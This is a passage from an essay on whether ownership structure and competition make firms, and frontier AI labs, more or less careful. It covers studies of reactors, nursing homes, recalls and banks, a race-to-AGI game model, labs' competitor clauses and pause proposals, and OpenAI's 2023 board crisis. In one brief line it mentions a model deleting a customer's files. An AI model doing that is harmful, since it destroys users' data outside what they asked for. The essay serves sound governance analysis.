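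The old utilities already had stockholders to earn profits for, but the transfers changed who paid when a reactor stopped. Once built, a reactor costs about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels. Since the more expensive plants set the market price, a reactor makes a lot of money when it runs and none when it stops. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power. The new owners had to bear the loss themselves, so they had a strong reason to prevent the kinds of failure that shut a reactor down.

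Nobody can observe the chance of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumed that reactors with fewer fires and malfunctions are also less likely to melt down. This is plausible but could be wrong if an owner fixes what causes frequent outages and ignores what causes very rare disasters. Hausman (2014) added on a London School of Economics blog that the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. The result might also not hold for a plant near the end of its life, because its owner has little future income to protect.

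She chose measures that operators can't easily fake, such as changes in power output, which the grid's meters record. Operators' own reports can be misleading. In French nuclear stations, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but didn't make them take more care. An operator that reports more incidents could therefore just be more honest. Ranking AI labs by the incidents they disclose will have the same problem.

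### Options, stock and product recalls

A new owner changes many things at once, including the managers, the debt and the strategy. Studies of pay look at a narrower question.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether stock options make chief executives careless about product safety. They followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, according to the NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the research, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. A company was more likely to recall a product in a given year if options had made up more of its chief executive's pay over the previous two years.

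The study's main weakness is that boards don't hand out options at random. A board that wants fast growth may grant more options and also rush products out, and the recalls would follow even if the options had no effect. In the University of Notre Dame's announcement of the study (Gilroy, 2015), Adam Wowak said that options aren't always to blame. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent for founders. This limits how far the study applies to AI, because founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX.

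Wowak suggested that stock might give a better balance, since a stockholder loses money when a risk goes badly, but a newer study makes that look less promising. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, by Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and three co-authors, examined 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device companies from 2002 to 2015. It found that companies were slower to recall faulty devices when the chief executive owned more of the stock, and that the delay was worst for the most dangerous defects. A 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a delay of 26 days, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*.

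Waiting also cost these chief executives money, because an extra three weeks nearly doubled the stock market's penalty for a recall, on average. Greed doesn't explain the delay very well, unless the executives were gambling that they would never have to recall the device. Someone with a fortune in the company may find it hard to believe that its product is dangerous. This study also shows only a correlation, though its authors tested for reverse causality and got consistent results.

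The two studies show that recalls are an ambiguous measure of safety, because a company with few recalls may make safe products or may be slow to admit that its products are unsafe.

### Banks in the 2008 crisis

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, used data on 95 large American banks to test whether banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives had more of their own money at stake. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount a chief executive stood to gain or lose with the share price was associated with stock returns that were 9.6 percentage points lower. Options and cash bonuses made no measurable difference.

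These chief executives don't seem to have seen the crash coming. Few sold their shares beforehand, and the average loss was $31.5 million each, though the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks that they expected to pay off for stockholders. If so, large shareholdings didn't protect the banks from their chiefs' mistakes. The finding about options is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the options already had value before the crisis and so behaved more like stock.

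Bhagat and Bolton (2011) reached a different conclusion about the cause. They examined what the chief executives of 14 of the largest financial institutions gained from 2000 to 2008, including from trades in their own companies' stock, and concluded that pay had encouraged excessive risk. A chief executive who sells shares for years before a crash can come out ahead even after losing $30 million in the crash.

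Debt may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95, so its stockholders own $5. It makes a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing $10. If the bet wins, the stockholders have $15. If it loses, they have nothing and the lenders lose $5. The stockholders end up with $7.50 on average, so they profit from a bet that creates no value. If the bank owed only $50, they would end up with $60 or $40, for an average of $50, which is what they had before the bet.

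Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú's *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis* examined 129 financial firms. Firms whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price were more likely to fail, but only if the firms had a lot of debt. An AI lab can be in a similar position without heavy debt, because the victims of an accident would bear losses as a bank's lenders do when it fails.

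Stock held by managers below the chief executive may also matter more than the chief executive's own. Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2016), in *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures*, compared 85 American banks that failed with 256 that survived. Banks were more likely to fail if managers below the chief executive held a lot of stock, while the chief executive's holdings had no direct effect. Berger et al. suggest that chief executives hold back from taking risks because the public will blame them for a failure.

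This evidence comes from a single crisis, and the banks with heavily invested managers may have differed in other ways. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured losses to stockholders, who had agreed to take a risk, rather than harm to the public.

### Companies that foundations own

None of these studies involves an owner like the OpenAI Foundation. The closest comparison is in Denmark, where foundations control several large companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners.

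An owner as patient as a foundation might accept a delay that a venture capital firm would fight. But a company's survival and debt are weak measures of the harm it does to outsiders, and a founder who leaves his company to a foundation may have run it cautiously anyway. A foundation that seldom replaces managers may also be slow to remove a reckless one.

### Why the results differ

The best evidence on why again comes from nursing homes. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026) found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* that private equity owners responded more strongly than other owners to local competition. In highly competitive areas, they increased registered nurses' share of the staff by about 20% and spent more on nursing overall. In less competitive areas, the increase was about 8%, and they paid for it by cutting other nursing staff. Competition had this effect even among homes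 that a firm had bought in the same deal, so it probably doesn't come from different buyers picking different homes.

Public information also affected staffing. In December 2008, the government began to publish star ratings that made nursing homes easier to compare. Private equity homes then increased their share of registered nurses by about 17% more than similar homes did. They also cut practical nurses, who counted for less in the ratings. Gandhi and colleagues measured staffing rather than deaths, so some of the change may have been an effort to look good.

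Competition and information may also explain results from other industries. Private equity ownership improved food safety in restaurants, where customers can easily judge quality and eat somewhere else. It harmed students at private colleges, where quality is hard to judge and changing schools is expensive.

Inspections also help, though less when they are predictable. Nursing homes are inspected about once a year on a predictable schedule, and they improve their staffing beforehand. *Improving Nursing Homes in America* describes work by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), who estimate that the threat of inspection saves 850 lives a year and that unpredictable visits would save 954.

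| Industry | Can outsiders see the harm? | Does a regulator inspect? | Does an accident stop the owner's income? | Can customers judge safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Small failures, but not meltdown risk | Yes, and it can close a plant | Yes | No, but they don't choose a reactor |
| Nursing homes | Poorly, since many patients are already ill | Yes, about once a year | Usually not | Poorly, though ratings help |
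| Medical devices | Often late | Yes, but companies start most recalls | Partly | Poorly |
| Banks before 2008 | Not until the crisis | Yes | Yes, but often years later | Poorly |
| Frontier AI | Some kinds | No inspector comparable to the NRC | Only if the lab has to withdraw the model | For their own use, but not for strangers |

The studies don't isolate each of these conditions, so the table is partly a judgment about what caused the results. But it fits the idea that a stronger profit motive makes owners work harder at whatever is profitable, so they take more care when accidents would cost them money and less when other people would bear the losses.

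### How frontier AI compares

Some harms from AI are easy to see. A customer notices when a model deletes her files, and the Hugging Face breach was public enough to embarrass OpenAI. But the chance of a catastrophe is as hard to observe as the chance of a nuclear meltdown. Hausman could instead study decades of fires and malfunctions at nuclear plants, but AI researchers have no record that long.

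The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants and can order a plant to shut. No American agency both keeps inspectors at AI labs and can order a lab to shut. The government has other ways to delay a model's release, but the outside assessors at OpenAI can't stop one.

The biggest difference between reactors and AI labs is probably how precautions affect income. A reactor owner who skips maintenance risks losing revenue, but a lab that skips a safety test before release starts earning sooner. So the profit motive that seems to have made reactors safer gives labs a reason to skip tests. This changes somewhat after release, because withdrawing a popular model would be very expensive. A regulator with a credible threat to take dangerous models offline could therefore make profit-seeking labs more careful.

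Nuclear companies also have reasons to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up their own inspection body because they realized that an accident at one plant could close all of them. Federal law also makes them share the cost of paying victims. As of 2010, an accident anywhere could cost each company about $112 million per reactor. A disaster at one AI lab might bring restrictions on the others, but the labs have no comparable pool.

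Customers can test an AI model for risks to themselves, but they have little reason to check it for risks to strangers. Star ratings for AI models might therefore do less than they did for nursing homes, where patients and their families were choosing care for themselves. For the same reason, competition may do less for safety at AI labs than at nursing homes, even though the labs compete at least as hard.

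## How far does competition override what a lab's owners want?

Competition pushed some nursing homes to hire more nurses, but it may push AI labs to test less. In a race dynamic, each lab takes fewer precautions than it would without rivals because it fears that one of them will get ahead. If this pressure is strong enough, a lab's governance structure hardly matters, because a lab controlled by a charity and one controlled by a hedge fund would both rush.

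### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

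A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is "enmity," or how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each can gain by lowering its own slightly. Lowering it by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. An extra win is worth 0.8, because the AI works safely 80% of the time and a rival's win is worth nothing, so the team's expected payoff rises by 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

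Each team gains by cutting corners until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone. At that point, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.5, so the race leaves both teams worse off by their own standards.

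For *n* teams with the same enmity, the equilibrium safety level is

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution and the danger disappears. But five teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of only 0.2, which makes a disaster 80% likely, and their enmity would have to fall to 0.2 before they took every precaution. A high *μ* makes the race safer because talent then matters more than haste.

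The model's strangest result is that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

*s* = lead / *e*.

With an enmity of 1, a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more would let the second team overtake it by taking fewer precautions. This version is probably closest to the labs' situation, since they sell their models and outsiders rank them every few weeks.

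### Where ownership comes in

Enmity is the fraction of a good outcome's value that a team gets only by winning. Suppose a founder values safe, powerful AI at 60 whoever builds it, because it would cure diseases, and at 40 more if her own lab builds it. Her enmity is 40/100, or 0.4. If she also owned stock that made winning worth another 100 to her, her enmity would rise to 140/200, or 0.7. In a two-team race against someone just like her, the stock would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 29%.

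Enmity between labs is greater when the winner keeps the gains than when the gains are shared. OpenAI's old profit cap should have reduced enmity a little, at least for investors who expected to reach the cap. An investor who owns shares in two competing labs should also care less which one wins.

But a person can have high enmity without owning a stake in the lab. Someone who thinks that a rival would build AI carelessly, or let a dictator control it, has an unselfish reason to want to win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers." A mission guardian who believed this might hurry as much as a stockholder.

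The model exaggerates the race by assuming that the winner takes everything. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, according to figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A lab can evidently fall behind for a few months and still do very well. On the other hand, the model assumes that each team suffers all the harm from a disaster, while a real lab's owners would suffer only part of it.

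In the 2013 model with public information, a leader always becomes less careful as its rival gets closer. A later preliminary draft, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), found an exception when competitors are very hostile. One that is slightly behind may cut corners as a gamble to get ahead, so the shared risk can fall if it catches up. The draft also found that if competitors are holding back the riskiest technology, research that makes it safer may tempt them to use it, which can cancel the benefit.

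### Must a careful lab stay at the frontier?

Anthropic justifies competing mainly by arguing that a careful lab needs to be at the frontier to have any influence. It wrote in its February 2026 safety framework that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top," in which a lab shows that it can build carefully and still make money, and its competitors copy it.

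In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, it matters a great deal who the developers are.

There is some evidence that other labs copied Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first, in September 2023, and that the same ideas informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. The other labs might have done this anyway, but the timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence. Anthropic also expected that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it admits that the tests were too ambiguous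 to persuade anyone.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei proposed rules for slowing it down. This is a good reason not to leave the rules to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the world would be safer if Anthropic quit the race.

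A more basic objection is that even a careful lab adds a competitor to the race. Armstrong and colleagues gave all their teams the same enmity, but solving their equations for teams with different enmities shows what the objection depends on. In the table below, a "hostile" lab has an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 1, and no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own.

| Labs in the race | Hostile labs' safety level | Other lab's safety level | Chance of disaster |
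|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile labs | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Three hostile labs | 0.33 | – | 67% |
| Two hostile labs and one that doesn't mind who wins | 0.43 | 0.68 | 54% |
| Two hostile labs and one that always takes every precaution | 0.48 | 1.00 | 50% |

The lab that doesn't mind who wins has no selfish reason to hurry, but it still cuts its safety level to 0.68 because every race it wins is one that a more reckless lab loses. This is the argument for staying at the frontier, and its arithmetic is correct if the other labs' safety levels stay fixed. But the hostile labs respond to the extra competition by cutting theirs from 0.50 to 0.43.

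Whether the well-meaning lab helps depends on what would have happened without it. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to 54% if it takes the place of a third hostile lab, but rises from 50% to 54% if it is an extra competitor. So the argument for Anthropic depends partly on whether its researchers and investors would otherwise have built up a less careful lab, which nobody can know.

A lab that always takes every precaution wins fewer than four races in a hundred, and the chance of disaster is still about 50%. The chance is 54% if that lab adjusts its precautions to the competition instead, because the hostile labs take more precautions when they know the third lab will take all of them. This is a small point in favor of binding promises.

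These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The model also leaves out the benefits Anthropic cares about most, which are inventing safety methods that others adopt and persuading governments to act.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

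In the model, if the second of two teams drops out, the leader no longer has to protect its lead and can take every precaution. A credible promise from OpenAI to drop out would help even before it did so, because the leader could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. The leader would still have to worry about any other competitors.

OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies for the help it has promised. A lab's leaders can almost always find a reason to think that a competitor isn't safety-conscious enough or isn't that close to building AGI. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when its shares had the most to gain from winning, and no rival has an obvious way to enforce it. By late 2026, Anthropic arguably qualified, since it had the strongest public model and believed that AI was about to speed up its research dramatically, but OpenAI was still competing with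 it.

### How rivalry entered the safety rules

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safety requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model with that dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

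OpenAI reasons that its safeguards do less good when a rival is careless. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, blocking such requests in ChatGPT protects fewer people. This reasoning is sensible for one lab, but if every lab promised only to be somewhat more careful than the worst one, the worst one would set the standard for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

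Anthropic had made a stronger promise. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures can't keep up. The word "implicitly" left some room for argument, but GovAI also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. From October 2024, however, the policy had its own clause on competitors, under which Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

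The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An executive told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor.

Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. It said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that some of the safeguards might be impossible for a single company to build, citing a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible." Competition was only part of Anthropic's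 explanation, though it was the part most coverage reported.

The new policy does promise delays in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which the July 2026 version defines as models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

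Anthropic has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. The first promise closely matches the model's rule for public information, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and its policy now reads that it "would strongly consider pausing." Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification. The wording is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause, but it makes it harder for the company to argue later that its policy ruled out a pause.

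These clauses soon became relevant. Rijo reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to warn that it "may imminently meet" its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But OpenAI's best public model was roughly as good as Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have had trouble showing that no competitor was close. It would have had as much trouble showing that every competitor had contained the risk.

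Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will release models whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments. He would still rather Anthropic drop the promise openly than break it quietly later. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had led to a long pause, and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful labs pause while others go ahead, had "not yet arisen."

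### Asking to slow down together

In 2026, many people at the labs began to argue that the labs should slow down together, since none would do it alone. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly let whoever kept going take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

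In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, employees of the main labs ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They don't ask anyone to stop or slow down immediately (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories by July 29.

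The signatories came from labs with very different owners. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

This is good evidence that people at the labs feel the pressure, whoever owns their company, but weaker evidence that they are right about its strength. Signing required little sacrifice, and people who get rich if their lab keeps going have a financial incentive to believe that no lab can stop alone.

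A lab that would slow down if its rivals did is not in a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in one. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A lab willing to slow down with its rivals needs a way to check that they have slowed, and once it has that, it has no reason to cheat.

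In the model, whether a team gains by breaking an agreement to be careful depends on enmity. Suppose a team knows that its only rival is taking every precaution. With an enmity of 1, the team does best by cutting its own safety level to about 0.82, so the agreement would break down unless someone enforced it. With an enmity of 0.5 or less, it does best by taking every precaution too. Ownership could therefore matter even if no lab will slow down alone, because labs whose owners gain less from winning should find it easier to keep an agreement.

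In September, Amodei went further and wrote that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. But Anthropic didn't offer to slow down alone in its prospectus the next month. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will host outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but the rest of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that its business depends on AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build this. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while it hurries, but investors who bought the stock expecting it to build such AI may not welcome even a coordinated slowdown.

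Anthropic's spending adds to the pressure. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if it paused training. It could use some of the idle computers to serve customers, so not all of this money would be wasted. But a lab that has promised to spend so much needs its revenue to keep growing, even if no rival is about to overtake it.

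### Did different structures lead to the same concessions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have different structures, but both now let their safety rules depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind, which has no mission guardian, also said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Its chief executive has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor.

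This agreement suggests that competition matters more than structure, at least for what labs are willing to promise. OpenAI also added its clause six months before it removed the caps on investors' profits, so removing them can't have prompted the clause, although OpenAI was already planning to restructure.

The three labs' policies may agree for other reasons. Executives wrote the rules at all three, and they read one another's policies, so one lab's escape clause makes the next one easier to justify. Competition also may not have overridden anyone's wishes. In the model, even a lab that doesn't mind who wins cuts its precautions when its rivals are reckless enough, so trustees who cared only about humanity might have approved the same clauses. Under Anthropic's policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the changes went through the structure that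 was supposed to protect the mission.

Anthropic's change of policy is useful evidence because the same founders were in charge in 2023 and 2026, and the trust existed throughout. Between those years, competition became much fiercer, and the company dropped its promise to pause. But the founders' shares also became worth many times more, and the company learned how ambiguous its tests were. Any of these three developments could explain the decision.

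The labs' actions have been less uniform than their promises. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports, and Anthropic delayed training a frontier model by more than a month to protect it from theft. Both labs acted without waiting for their competitors, and neither stopped competing. So a lab's leaders seem able to delay training for safety by at least a few weeks if they want to, although both of these delays also protected the lab itself.

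## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power in 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned as chief executive five days later. The firing is the clearest case of the people responsible for protecting a frontier lab's mission openly using their power against its management. Many participants later testified about it in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury ruled against him in May 2026.

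Nobody seriously disputed that the board could fire Altman, but it reversed the decision because nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. One explanation is that money and staff counted for more than legal power. Another is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. A third, more surprising explanation is that directors charged with protecting a mission are themselves a hazard.

### The board's legal power

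In 2023, a nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that ran OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so investors couldn't replace them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors' only obligation seems to have been to the mission of building artificial general intelligence that "is safe and benefits all of humanity." Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but couldn't appoint a director.

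The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the research organization RAND. Any four members could remove Altman.

For a long time, Altman's critics on the board lacked the four votes needed to remove him. Sutskever testified, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had been thinking of proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which was the case only after several directors had left for various reasons. The board had held the legal power to remove Altman for years, but whether it could use that power depended on who the directors were.

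### What worried the directors

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) meant to review certain models before release. In 2022, a new version of Microsoft's Bing used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it, according to a letter from two members of Congress that The Verge (2024) reported. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the episode at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls it one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

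In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she wasn't a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

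Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, made the most serious accusation. She testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Sutskever's deposition.

It is less clear whether the model had a safety review. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released it without one. But AI Directory reports that Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly passed on, gave Murati a different account, and that she sent the model through the DSB anyway. If so, the review took place because one executive didn't take the chief executive's word, which is a weak safeguard.

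Murati shared her evidence with Sutskever, who put it into a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

Toner and McCauley described a board that couldn't do its job. In video testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause," but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist investors,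 but this required management to keep the board informed.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial doesn't settle what he told Murati about the DSB. OpenAI's lawyers cast more doubt on the memo when they questioned Sutskever. Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon about the matter and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to.

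### Five days in November

Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document on November 16 that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day. They also took Brockman off the board, and he quit the company. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before everyone else. The board announced that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples.

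That weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run both. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that Toner seemed to support it most. He didn't know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Joining a safety-conscious rival had some basis in OpenAI's charter, but the merger would have put former OpenAI employees in charge of a staff that wanted Altman back.

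Investors were also trying to get Altman reinstated. The investment firm Thrive Capital, which helped lead the effort, had been preparing a tender offer, an organized sale that would let employees cash in their shares. The planned price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, which gave many employees a large financial stake in his return.

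OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think this was such a case. Her answer made legal sense because the directors owed their loyalty to the mission rather than to the company's survival, but it was very unlikely to win over employees.

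On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. By Monday, most of them had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees signed, while Field reports more than 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had signed the document firing Altman four days earlier, also signed.

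The board gave in on November 22 and reinstated Altman as chief executive, although he didn't rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo kept his seat, but the other directors who had voted to fire Altman left the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had the discretion to fire him but that his conduct hadn't required it.

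Murati's testimony partly supports this. She said her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Much of Sutskever's memo was about similar problems, such as Altman telling him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would run.

The directors saw trust and safety as linked. In a statement that weekend, they wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." Directors who can't trust what they're told about safety reviews can't tell which models to stop. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued similarly at the trial that a board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed its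 version of the facts was true, but his point doesn't depend on his being neutral.

So WilmerHale and the directors could both be right. The directors were trying to remove a chief executive who, in their view, made it impossible to oversee safety at all. They don't seem to have been trying to stop a particular dangerous model. But they might also have lost trust in a chief executive who misled them about ordinary business, and the documents about feuding executives suggest that safety was only part of their complaint.

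### Could the board have held out?

The first explanation is that money and staff outweighed the board's legal power. The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't make anyone work there. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift explains Altman's return in much the same way.

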